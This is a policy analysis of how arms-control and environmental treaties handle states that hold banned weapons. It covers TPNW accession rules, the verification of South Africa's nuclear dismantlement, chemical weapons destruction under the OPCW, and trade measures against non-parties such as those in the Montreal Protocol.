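The NPT has no equivalent of join-and-destroy, in which a state joins and then disarms on a timetable. Its 1967 cut-off keeps India, Pakistan and Israel from joining as nuclear-weapon states, so they would have to give up their weapons first, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. In a 2024 paper from the NPT's review process, the parties again called on the states outside the treaty to join "without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon States" and to put their nuclear facilities under safeguards.

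An amendment to change this would need the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states and a majority of all the parties. Many governments would resist, because recognising India would reward it for staying out of the treaty while they kept their promise not to build a bomb. The rule protects that bargain, but it gives the three states no step between keeping their arsenals and giving them up.

The Chemical Weapons Convention admits possessors and gives them time to disarm, but it treats late joiners differently from the TPNW. Original members had to destroy their stocks within ten years of the convention's entry into force, by 29 April 2007, although the United States and Russia needed extensions and finished years late. The same deadline applied to states that joined before that date, so one that joined in 2003 had four years. Under Article IV(8), states that join after the deadline must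 destroy their weapons "as soon as possible", and the 41-member Executive Council decides the order of destruction and the verification procedures. The Council gave Syria, which joined in 2013, until the middle of 2014.

A chemical weapons state that joined late therefore had less time than if it had joined early. Under the TPNW, the ten years start afresh for each new member, so a possessor that joins in 2050 can have as long as one that joins in 2028. This is probably unavoidable, since a common deadline counted from 2021 would run out in 2031, perhaps before any possessor had joined. A fresh period also makes the terms less daunting for a hesitant government, but it means the timetable gives possessors no reason to join early.

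The chemical convention was also better prepared for states that joined late, because its Council and a permanent inspectorate already existed. Its original members included states with large stocks to destroy, so inspectors had work from the beginning. The TPNW's parties have nothing to inspect, and would have to staff and pay for an authority that might wait decades for its first case.

### Disarming before a rival does

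Nuclear-armed governments' main objection is that the treaty would bind them while their rivals kept their weapons. If Pakistan joined alone, then 90 days after depositing its accession it would lose the right to threaten nuclear retaliation, while India would have no new obligations. Pakistan could not make its membership conditional on India's, because the treaty forbids reservations. The 1967 Latin American treaty was more flexible, letting each state decide whether to be bound before its neighbours were.

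Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor calls the charge of "unilateral" disarmament misleading. It argues that a state should be able to disarm alone, and that many of the treaty's critics want North Korea to do so. Few people would expect this of the United States or Russia, which could agree to eliminate their weapons together and make that commitment binding through the treaty. This is legally correct. Two rivals could deposit their accessions on the same day and submit matching plans under which each destroyed a given number of warheads in the same month. Article 8 also lets the parties discuss additional protocols, which could set special terms for such a pair.

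Rival states would have to negotiate matching reductions, inspections and responses to cheating themselves, and this is the hardest part of disarmament. If they had already agreed on these, Article 4 would add a permanent legal commitment and approval by the other parties, but it does little to help them reach that agreement.

The treaty's parties give a more radical answer, that nuclear weapons do not make their owners safe. In 2023 they asked Austria to coordinate a study of their own security concerns, partly to challenge deterrence with evidence about the consequences and risks of nuclear weapons. Their 2025 declaration describes the weapons as a threat to every state's security, including the states that have them. If that is true, a government gains from disarming even when its rival does not. Few leaders with a nuclear-armed enemy are likely to accept this, and a commentary from Australia's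 Lowy Institute says advocates must make a credible case for abolition. At the 2026 review conference the parties promised more constructive dialogue with the absent nuclear-armed states, according to Jiji.

A state that regretted joining could withdraw under Article 17 on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the state itself decides whether they have. In the invented case, Lorvania could give notice in 2033 and leave in 2034 with whatever warheads it had not yet destroyed. This should reassure a government that is nervous about joining, but it should also worry neighbours who relied on its promise to disarm. If the state is a party to an armed conflict when the 12 months end, however, the treaty continues to bind it until it is no longer in one. A state attacked halfway through its disarmament would therefore have no lawful way to bring its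 remaining weapons back into use during the war, when its generals would most want them.

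## How dismantling has been verified

When a state gives up a weapon, other governments want to know whether it destroyed everything on its list and whether the list was complete. Inspectors can answer the first question by watching the destruction, but not the second, because a government that cheats keeps its undeclared weapons somewhere else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a declaration "correct" if the state has what it says it has, and "complete" if it has nothing else. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, published by the American government laboratory PNNL, former IAEA inspectors recall working out these terms in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's head.

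South Africa dismantled its weapons before any inspector arrived, as a state taking the TPNW's destroy-and-join route would.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa decided in 1974 to build a small nuclear deterrent. By November 1989 it had six finished devices and the uranium core for a seventh, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). By then the threats on its borders had eased, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to join the NPT. The plant that made the bomb material closed on 1 February 1990, and on 26 February de Klerk ordered the devices dismantled. Engineers melted down the highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235, compared with less than 1 per cent in nature). They returned the last of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991.

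South Africa had joined the NPT that July. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, and in October it sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list included the uranium but did not mention that some of it had been inside bombs. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, argues that NPT obligations apply only from the date a state joins, so the government had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended.

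The IAEA's member states had asked it to verify that the list was complete. It first answered, in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), that inspectors had found "no evidence" that anything was missing. The inspectors had visited Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a corrugated metal building that the air force was said to use for storage and as a workshop. They reported no sign of a nuclear test there. No test had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s to test nuclear devices. Stumpf writes that in 1987 South Africa put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts, presumably the building the inspectors visited.

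The inspectors had suspicions. Demetrius Perricos, who led the later work on the weapons, recalls in the PNNL conversations that South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could need, and that the agency would eventually have had to say so. De Klerk told parliament about the programme first, on 24 March 1993, a day after officials had finished destroying most of the classified documents.

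The inspectors then had to verify the destruction of bombs that had already been dismantled. They audited the transfers of uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built the bombs, and concluded that all of it had been returned. They compared the logbook for each weapon with handwritten lists of dismantled parts and with the serial numbers on parts that Armscor had kept. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could follow Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault cross-checking the papers. Afterwards the inspectors had the papers burned in the desert because someone could have used them to build a bomb.

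South Africa had kept no record of dismantling its first device or of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments. The inspectors and South Africa agreed to consider a test shaft irreversibly destroyed once restoring it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one. In July 1993, South African workers filled both shafts with sand and reinforced concrete while inspectors watched.

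### Balancing the uranium

Even if all six bombs were gone, South Africa could have hidden enough uranium for more. To rule this out, the inspectors needed to know how much enriched uranium its plant had ever made.

An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. Apart from process losses, the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in one or the other, so:

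uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the tails

Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, did this calculation as an outsider. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and South Africa said that its tails contained 0.456 per cent on average. The plant had therefore extracted about 2.55 grams of uranium-235 for each kilogram of tails. It had left roughly 370,000 kilograms of tails, which gives about 945 kilograms of uranium-235 in the product. Some of those tails came from starting up the plant or from making reactor fuel, and after allowing for them Cochran arrived at about 750 kilograms.

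The weak point was the figure for the tails, which had a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, or 263 kilograms of uranium-235 across 370,000 kilograms. Doubling the standard error, the usual way to get a range that should contain the true value about 95 times in 100, gives a margin of 526 kilograms either way. Cochran's figures imply that a bomb of the simple South African type needed roughly 61 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains about 55 kilograms of uranium-235. The margin was therefore enough for nine bombs, more than South Africa had ever built.

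The error was so large because the plant's managers had regarded the tails as nearly worthless and had not weighed or analysed them accurately. The cylinders also held layers of material of different composition, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent uranium-235. South African officials said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of the 526-kilogram margin, or under 105 kilograms. But 105 kilograms is almost two bombs' worth, and the calculation could not show whether someone had hidden material or the plant had measured the tails badly.

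The inspectors therefore estimated the plant's output from its operating records. A safeguards agreement requires a state to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa had kept about fifteen years' worth. They covered feed and product, when each part of the plant was running, and electricity consumption from 1980 onwards. Scientists who had worked on the process also told the inspectors about chemical losses specific to it. One inspector reconstructed the plant's history by hand and estimated how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. He recalls in PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* that he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own.

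The records could have been forgeries, so the inspectors sent samples to the FBI and to laboratories in other countries, which dated the ink and paper and agreed that the records were genuine. In September 1993, after 21 months of work, the IAEA said that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have produced. A small hidden stock could still have fitted within the uncertainty. Cochran's own estimate, expressed as uranium enriched to 90 per cent, was 735 kilograms with a margin of 53 kilograms, and that margin is nearly enough for one bomb.

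The estimated 735 kilograms would have been enough for about twelve bombs, but South Africa had made six. Much of the material was probably less enriched than the bomb-makers wanted. Albright (2015) agrees in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* that operating problems left the plant with less weapon-grade uranium than planned and a considerable amount of lower quality. The inspectors could measure the stock directly, but South Africa kept the total secret because it stored the material in one place.

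The agency kept looking for undeclared nuclear material in South Africa for many years. Its safeguards statement for 2010 was the first to list the country among the states where it had found no sign of any, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

This method would be much less reassuring in a larger programme. Suppose a state had made 100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and could account for it to within 1 per cent, far better than South Africa's tails allowed. The uncertainty of one tonne would be enough for 16 bombs of the South African type. Cochran thinks more advanced designs would have given South Africa four times as many weapons from the same material, which would mean about 65 in this example. Patton, Philippe and Mian (2019), in *Fit for Purpose*, therefore doubt that the South African experience would be enough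 for a larger, older or more advanced arsenal. They want more work on nuclear archaeology, which reconstructs past production independently, for example from physical traces in old reactors, instead of relying mainly on the owner's records.

### Destroying 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had far more to dismantle. Eight of them declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia held some 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers at a depot in Kentucky destroyed its last rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. That completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

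The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has used its own inspectors to verify the destruction of chemical weapons. A new member has 30 days to declare what it holds and where. Inspectors then visit the depots, compare the munitions with the declaration and seal the stores. They check each batch again when it arrives for destruction, to make sure no munitions were diverted on the way.

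At the large destruction plants, inspectors worked round the clock while the machinery was running. They watched, directly or by camera, as machines opened and drained the shells. They took samples to confirm that the contents were the declared agent, and checked weights and flow meters to see how much agent entered the furnace or the tank where chemicals neutralised it. They also made sure that nobody could refill the empty casings. By the end, the OPCW could compare the quantity destroyed with the quantity declared for each type.

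Verifying the destruction of chemical weapons was slow and expensive but technically straightforward. The formula for mustard gas, for example, has been public for more than a century, so an owner revealed little by letting inspectors test the material due to be destroyed.

Confirming that a declaration is complete is much harder, even with a permanent inspectorate. Less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The OPCW confirmed which chemical was used, but its tests could not show who had made it. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No government used this power in the convention's first quarter-century,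 perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, helped arrange for Syria to join instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams removed them by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. By January 2016 contractors in several countries had destroyed the rest.

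This operation succeeded in destroying the weapons Syria had declared. But in 2014 the OPCW had also begun examining the declaration. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none, and the government amended its declaration more than a dozen times, often after the inspectors had confronted it with their results. In April 2017 sarin killed scores of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. By late 2024 the inspectors had raised 26 questions about the declaration and considered only seven resolved.

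The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was false, but they could not make Bashar al-Assad's government show them what was missing. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, but it still did not cooperate. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW back, and its teams returned in March 2025. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now believed there might be more than 100 others. In October 2025 its Executive Council approved faster procedures for destroying anything the teams found. The search continued into 2026, more than a decade after Syria first promised a full account.

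### The biological ban has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It requires no declarations and has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries. Around the time the treaty came into force, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and although the United States suspected a weapons accident, the treaty gave it no right to inspect the site. The outside world learned the true scale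 of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The first objection has some force. A weapons programme can regrow its stock from a single vial, so inspectors cannot check it by adding up material, as they did with South Africa's uranium, and the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax. But the Soviet programme occupied many large sites with military guards and thousands of staff. Regular visits would probably have made it harder to hide, even if they could not prove that every laboratory was complying.

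Patton and colleagues put the OPCW's annual budget at about $75 million in 2019, and the running costs of the biological convention's support unit at around $200,000.

### Inspecting an unwilling state

Inspectors have the best chance of verifying dismantling when the banned item contains something they can count, the state has kept good records, inspectors can go where they like, and the government wants them to succeed. South Africa met all these conditions. It gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any place at any time, "within reason", and let inspectors question the people who had run the plant.

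Iraq's nuclear programme met very few of them. IAEA Bulletin (1994) acknowledges that the programme's scale became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later counted more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites in six years. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found important documents. The inspectors still uncovered the programme and destroyed or disabled what remained, so a government's cooperation is not strictly necessary. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had given the inspectors exceptional powers and backed them with sanctions. A treaty body dealing with an unwilling nuclear power could not expect anything similar. Robert Kelley, who worked in both countries, describes the South African inspections as voluntary and the Iraqi ones as confrontational.

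A disarming state's willingness to cooperate can also run out. Stumpf complains that outside governments put unnecessary pressure on South Africa during the investigation, and thinks this could have derailed it in other circumstances. His committee had an interest in being believed, but the point is reasonable. A government that has disarmed voluntarily still has opponents at home who regret it, and inspectors could strengthen those opponents by treating every gap in a fifteen-year-old ledger as evidence of cheating. But if inspectors accept every explanation, their approval will mean little to the state's neighbours. The inspectors in South Africa balanced these risks well, mostly because they had detailed evidence to argue about.

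### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear warheads are easy to count and contain material that inspectors know how to measure, but their design is secret. Detailed measurements could reveal a warhead's shape and composition to a rival, or help another state build a bomb. If inspectors measure nothing, however, a government could dismantle dummies in front of them and keep the real warheads.

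One solution is for a machine to take the sensitive measurements and display only yes or no. Shea (2020), in *On Creating the TPNW Verification System*, describes how the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this from 1996 to 2002. Their equipment would check whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium had no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as is typical of weapons, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. A container that passed would hold a substantial amount of weapon-grade plutonium, but not necessarily a warhead, because a plain lump of the same metal could also pass.

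Both sides also have to trust the machine. The inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to give a positive result, and the owner fears that it contains a hidden recorder. Russian officials told the IAEA that their security experts might need up to 18 months to examine each piece of equipment. The agency might not get the equipment back, and if it did, inspectors would not be allowed to open it to check for tampering.

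Inspectors could instead compare each warhead with one that they already believe to be genuine. Physicists at Princeton have developed a way of doing this without recording the design. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The owner secretly loads an array of detectors with the exact negative of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce when neutrons pass through it.
2. The inspectors place an object in front of the array and send neutrons through it.
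3. If the object matches the genuine warhead, its pattern and the negative add up to an even field, which tells the inspectors nothing about the design.
4. If the object is different, the mismatch shows.

The inspectors can randomly choose which set of detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test, so the owner cannot prepare a set that would make a dummy pass. The detectors are tubes of fluid in which neutrons leave bubbles, so they don't require computers near the warhead. The physicists have shown in a laboratory that the technique can tell whether two ordinary objects match. Its main weakness is that if the reference warhead is a fake, every identical fake will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by picking the reference warhead at random from missiles on alert, which a state is unlikely to have armed with dummies.

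When Shea wrote, no state had accepted any of these methods, even hypothetically. A simpler alternative does not require measuring the warhead. Inspectors could put seals and numbered tags on it at the base, follow it to the dismantling plant and check everything that enters or leaves the building. The owner would melt the material into a form that no longer reveals the design, and the inspectors would then measure it with ordinary equipment. This leaves more doubt about what was in the casing. However, if the amount of plutonium and uranium is consistent with the number of warheads, and the material stays under safeguards, the state has at least given up that much bomb material.

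None of this would find a warhead that the state never declared. To find those, Shea suggests unannounced visits, radiation detectors, intelligence from other governments and possibly challenge inspections like those in the chemical convention. Shea accepts that checks on a nuclear-armed state will never be as clear or credible as safeguards on a state that has never had the bomb, because every nuclear-armed state has already dismantled warheads with no inspector present.

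### Who would do the checking for the TPNW

Shea, who spent more than 24 years in the IAEA's safeguards department, recommends creating a new agency to verify disarmament under the TPNW. He is certain that the IAEA, the obvious candidate, could do the technical work. He objects partly because states outside the TPNW sit on the IAEA's governing board and would have a say in how it carried out the task.

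Patton and colleagues also point out that the IAEA's practice has been to share sensitive weapons information only with inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. If Pakistan joined the TPNW before those five did, its most secret documents would go to inspectors from countries that had refused to join. South Africa's case shows that exceptions are possible, since Blix personally authorised Perricos to see weapons records, but a larger power might want firmer guarantees.

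To keep costs down, they propose building an authority in stages:

- At first, the treaty would have a support unit of a few people and a board of scientific advisers to work out standards. Comparable units for other treaties cost between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.
- When a nuclear-armed state decided to join, the parties would create a full organisation to negotiate its disarmament plan. It would have a small permanent staff and a list of trained inspectors to call on when needed.
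- After that state had disarmed, the organisation would shrink, keeping enough expertise for the next one.

The IAEA would measure the nuclear material once it was no longer secret. The list of inspectors reflects a lesson from Iraq. The first UN commission there, UNSCOM, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, and the United States used it to spy on Iraqi communications. The disclosure helped destroy its credibility. The commission's successor employed its own staff and by 2003 had trained 380 people from 55 countries.

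The TPNW's parties set up a scientific advisory group in 2022, so part of the first stage exists. The plan makes sense financially, but speed is a problem. A state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons has only 60 days to submit a disarmament plan, so the parties would need most of the second stage in place before that state deposited its accession.

Philippe and Mian question the emphasis on warheads in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*. They argue that cold-war inspections assumed two enemies would go on competing, whereas a state joining the TPNW would have decided to abandon nuclear weapons. It could show this by closing laboratories, changing its laws and budgets, demolishing missile silos in public and protecting employees who reported violations. Many of these steps would be visible by satellite, and all of them together would be difficult to fake.

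This would be convincing for a government like de Klerk's, but less so for one like Assad's, which joined a ban to avoid an attack. Employees in a dictatorship also may not believe a promise of protection. Still, the whistle-blower proposal has a precedent, since a defector revealed a weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of finding.

Their most practical suggestion is that a disarming state write down the full history of its programme at the start and seal it with a cryptographic code. Other governments would hold the code but could not use it to read the history. When the state later opened a page for inspectors, the code would show whether anyone had altered it. A government could still seal a false history, but it would have to invent decades of production figures before knowing which ones inspectors would ask about or what they would find in the old plants.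 The inspector who worked through South Africa's logbooks never doubted they were genuine, because after a while he could recognise the habits of the people who had filled them in.

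## Rules aimed at states outside the treaty

A treaty cannot make a state outside it admit inspectors, but it can set rules for how its own members deal with outsiders. According to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency, environmental treaties most often require members to encourage other states to join and to restrict trade with those that do not conform. Some arms treaties require both, and several also forbid members to help anyone else with the banned activity.

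### Refusing to trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, partly by how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 includes weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Members may send these only to one another, in small quantities and for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which textile dyers use and weapons-makers can turn into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may use in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics.

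Members may neither sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties nor buy from them, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. This rule took effect in April 2000, three years after the convention did. Until then, a non-party could buy the chemicals if it supplied a certificate promising to use them only for permitted purposes and not to pass them on, and stating the quantities, the uses and the users' names and addresses. Such a certificate is still enough to buy Schedule 3 chemicals. Under the text in Acts Online's *Transfers to States not party to this Convention*, members had to consider further measures after five years, but they have not banned these sales.

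The Schedule 2 ban has gaps because it exempts retail goods and products that contain only a little of a listed chemical, and because it depends on each member's customs service. Rautenbach and Kumar, who both work for the OPCW, acknowledge in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the imports and exports members declare have long failed to match. They attribute the mismatches to causes such as clerical errors and weak national laws.

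The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, went much further. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and to clean circuit boards. UNEP's *Article 4* sets out the rules for trade with non-parties, and OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how members applied them to the chemicals the treaty first covered.

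| Trade with non-parties in | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and related chemicals | No imports from 1990, no exports from 1993 | Took effect |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators | Members draw up a list and stop importing what is on it | List took effect in 1992 |
| Products made with them, such as circuit boards | Members decide whether an import ban is feasible | Dropped in 1993 |
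| Technology for making or using them | Members discourage exports and give no new subsidies for them | Took effect, except for recycling and similar equipment |

In the 1987 text, only developing countries had to stop exporting the chemicals to outsiders. Rich members could go on selling, but the sales counted against their own limits. The protocol defines consumption as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

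A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 was counted as consuming 80. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so if the 20 tonnes went to an outsider, its consumption counted as 100 and it had to use less at home to stay within its limit. This gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join. Members soon replaced this rule with a ban on exports to non-parties that applied to every member.

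Article 4 also has an unusual exemption. Members may trade as usual with an outside state if they find that it complies fully with the protocol's limits and it has submitted the data to prove it. A government that accepts the limits but objects to joining for some other reason can therefore avoid the penalty. Conversely, a member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

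### How much trade denial explains

South Korea, which joined the protocol in 1992, is the best evidence that these rules worked. It made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching were much higher than the aid it could expect. But in 1989 it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, mainly to the United States and Europe, which were in the protocol.

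The measure that most threatened those exports, a ban on goods made with CFCs, never took effect. In 1993 the protocol's experts advised against it because cleaning a circuit board with CFCs left no trace that a customs laboratory could detect. South Korea had joined while the ban was still possible, so the threat may have been enough to persuade it. It also had other reasons to join, since developing countries had ten extra years to comply and multinational companies had made clear that they were abandoning CFCs.

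The threat of lost trade did not persuade India and China to join, and both made clear that they would do so only if rich countries helped to pay for the change. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and a further $80 million once India and China joined. Before that, very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined. By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, and the 24 states outside it had about 120 million people in total.

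The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the fund. It thinks the fund was critical in bringing in India and China, after which the market outside the protocol was so small that almost every other state had an interest in joining. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the order of events and a few national cases.

Statistical studies only partly support it. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg's *Why Cooperate?* (2003) found little evidence that the behaviour of a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision to ratify the protocol. If fear of losing markets had been the main motive, countries would probably have followed their best customers. Sandler and Murdoch found that national income and two measures of public preferences explained most of the variation in how far countries cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s, and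 suggested that the treaty may have been more symbolic than cooperative. However, those cuts came before the import ban began in 1990, so they are weak evidence of why later members joined.

More recent work suggests that access to markets does matter. In *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) found that countries in regional trade agreements ratified the protocol's amendments faster, particularly if the agreements had clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. Their evidence concerns trade agreements, not Article 4 itself, and they note a shortage of rigorous research on the protocol's effects.

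A 2016 amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced earlier chemicals, and bars members from trading them with non-members from 2033. The United States ratified the amendment in 2022, after a campaign by industry and environmental groups. Senators argued that it would give American products an advantage in global markets, according to E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*. Even a leading power may therefore join a treaty to protect its exporters, at least when its companies already sell the substitutes.

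The evidence from the chemical weapons ban is thinner. Rautenbach and Kumar write that its trade rules have effectively promoted membership, but they offer no proof, and their employer runs the system. Better evidence comes from 1997, when American chemical manufacturers warned that staying out of the treaty could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. But the United States had already decided to destroy its stocks, so the threat of lost sales was at most an additional reason to ratify that April. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the treaty at the end of 2025. The first three evidently care more about security than about the price of industrial chemicals.

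### Helping an ally that keeps the weapon

The TPNW's ban on assisting "anyone" with forbidden acts covers help to governments that never joined. The rule takes nothing directly from a nuclear-armed state, but that state would lose the help of any ally that joined with those acts, and the loss could be large. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* counts 38 states whose conduct in 2025 was incompatible with the rule, including all 33 that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Some took part in nuclear planning and strike exercises or gave logistical support to nuclear forces. Their conduct didn't break the treaty because none of the 38 is a party to it.

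The rule does not prohibit alliances as such. Thailand and the Philippines are both American allies and parties to the TPNW. They can train with American troops as long as they do not help with nuclear operations. NATO's shared nuclear planning would make it much harder for its members to separate conventional cooperation from nuclear operations.

The negotiators of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions faced a similar problem. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the governments that wanted to ban them fought alongside the United States, which did not want a ban. Article 21 of the convention therefore lets members take part in military operations with non-parties that might use the weapon. A member still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

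If a Norwegian officer serving in a coalition calls for an air strike and the American pilot drops a cluster bomb, Norway has not broken the convention as long as the officer asked only for a strike. It has broken the convention if the officer alone could choose the weapon and asked for a cluster bomb. The text does not settle cases in between, such as a request that an American commander must approve.

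Under Article 21, members must also tell such allies about their own treaty obligations and do their best to discourage them from using the weapon. Critics including Human Rights Watch argue that the exception permits joint operations but not deliberate help with cluster munitions. Some governments read it more broadly. Australia's 2012 law allows the forces of non-parties to keep cluster munitions at bases on Australian soil, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to discourage their use.

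The exception probably made it easier for Britain, Germany, Canada and other NATO members to join, but it was not essential. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids assistance without any such exception, and by the end of 2012 every NATO member except the United States had joined it, some after declaring that joint operations alone would not count as assistance. A similar clause in the TPNW would be less useful, because NATO calls itself a nuclear alliance and a member would be asking for an exception from the alliance's declared policy. The clause would also remove most of the pressure that the assistance ban could put on the nuclear-armed states.

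### Promises from nuclear powers outside a zone

Treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region have protocols for outside states, such as the one to Latin America's Treaty of Tlatelolco. A nuclear power that signs one promises to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. It keeps its arsenal and takes on only the obligations in the protocol. All five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states had ratified the Tlatelolco protocol by 1979.

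Later zones have had less success. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. None of the five nuclear-weapon states signed the protocol for Southeast Asia's zone for more than 25 years after the zone was created in 1995. They objected largely because the zone extends far out to sea, where their submarines travel. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea cannot sign any of the protocols, which are open only to those five states.

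Some of the promises also have conditions. Britain and the United States reserved the right to reconsider theirs if a Latin American member attacked them with a nuclear power's support. Nobody inspects the warships of the states that made these promises. In 2003 Britain admitted that ships it had sent to the Falkland Islands in 1982 had carried nuclear depth charges. It said that the weapons never entered the islands' territorial waters and so did not breach the Tlatelolco protocols, but other governments had only Britain's statement as evidence.

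Still, a protocol gives a state that has the weapons something it can accept without disarming, and the TPNW has nothing comparable. Its members could add a protocol in which nuclear-armed states promised never to attack them. But while the protocol lasted, the members would be accepting that its signatories had nuclear weapons, which the members consider illegitimate in anyone's hands.

### Observers and invitations

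The TPNW's members must invite non-parties to their meetings as observers, and Article 12 requires members to encourage other states to join. Observers can listen and speak without accepting the bans, but Article 9 requires them to share the cost of the meeting. Each state's share follows an adjusted version of the United Nations' scale of contributions, so the United States, which pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, would probably owe the most if it attended.

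Germany and Norway attended as observers in 2022 and 2023, and Germany explained when it first attended that joining would conflict with its NATO commitments. No NATO member attended in 2026. Observers have so far come to show sympathy or hear the arguments, and no American ally that attended has gone on to join.

Members promote the treaty through speeches, diplomatic notes and visits. In 2025 this brought one ratification, by Ghana, and one signature, by Kyrgyzstan. Norwegian People's Aid counts another 41 states that support the treaty in UN votes but have not signed it, and reports that several have begun the domestic steps towards joining. Encouragement is most likely to work on governments like these, which agree with the treaty but have not found time to join.

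### Whose market the outsiders need

Refusing to trade with outsiders works only if members control something the outsiders want. In the OECD's list of 20 large users of ozone-depleting chemicals, the United States, the European Community and Japan accounted for 73 per cent of consumption in 1986, and South Korea for 1 per cent. The first 46 countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. A small exporter outside the protocol lost access to most of its customers, while members lost little by refusing to trade with it. India used even less than South Korea, but the OECD judges that countries with large domestic economies could have supplied themselves. The threat was therefore weakest against the states whose future consumption worried members most, and members paid those states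 to join.

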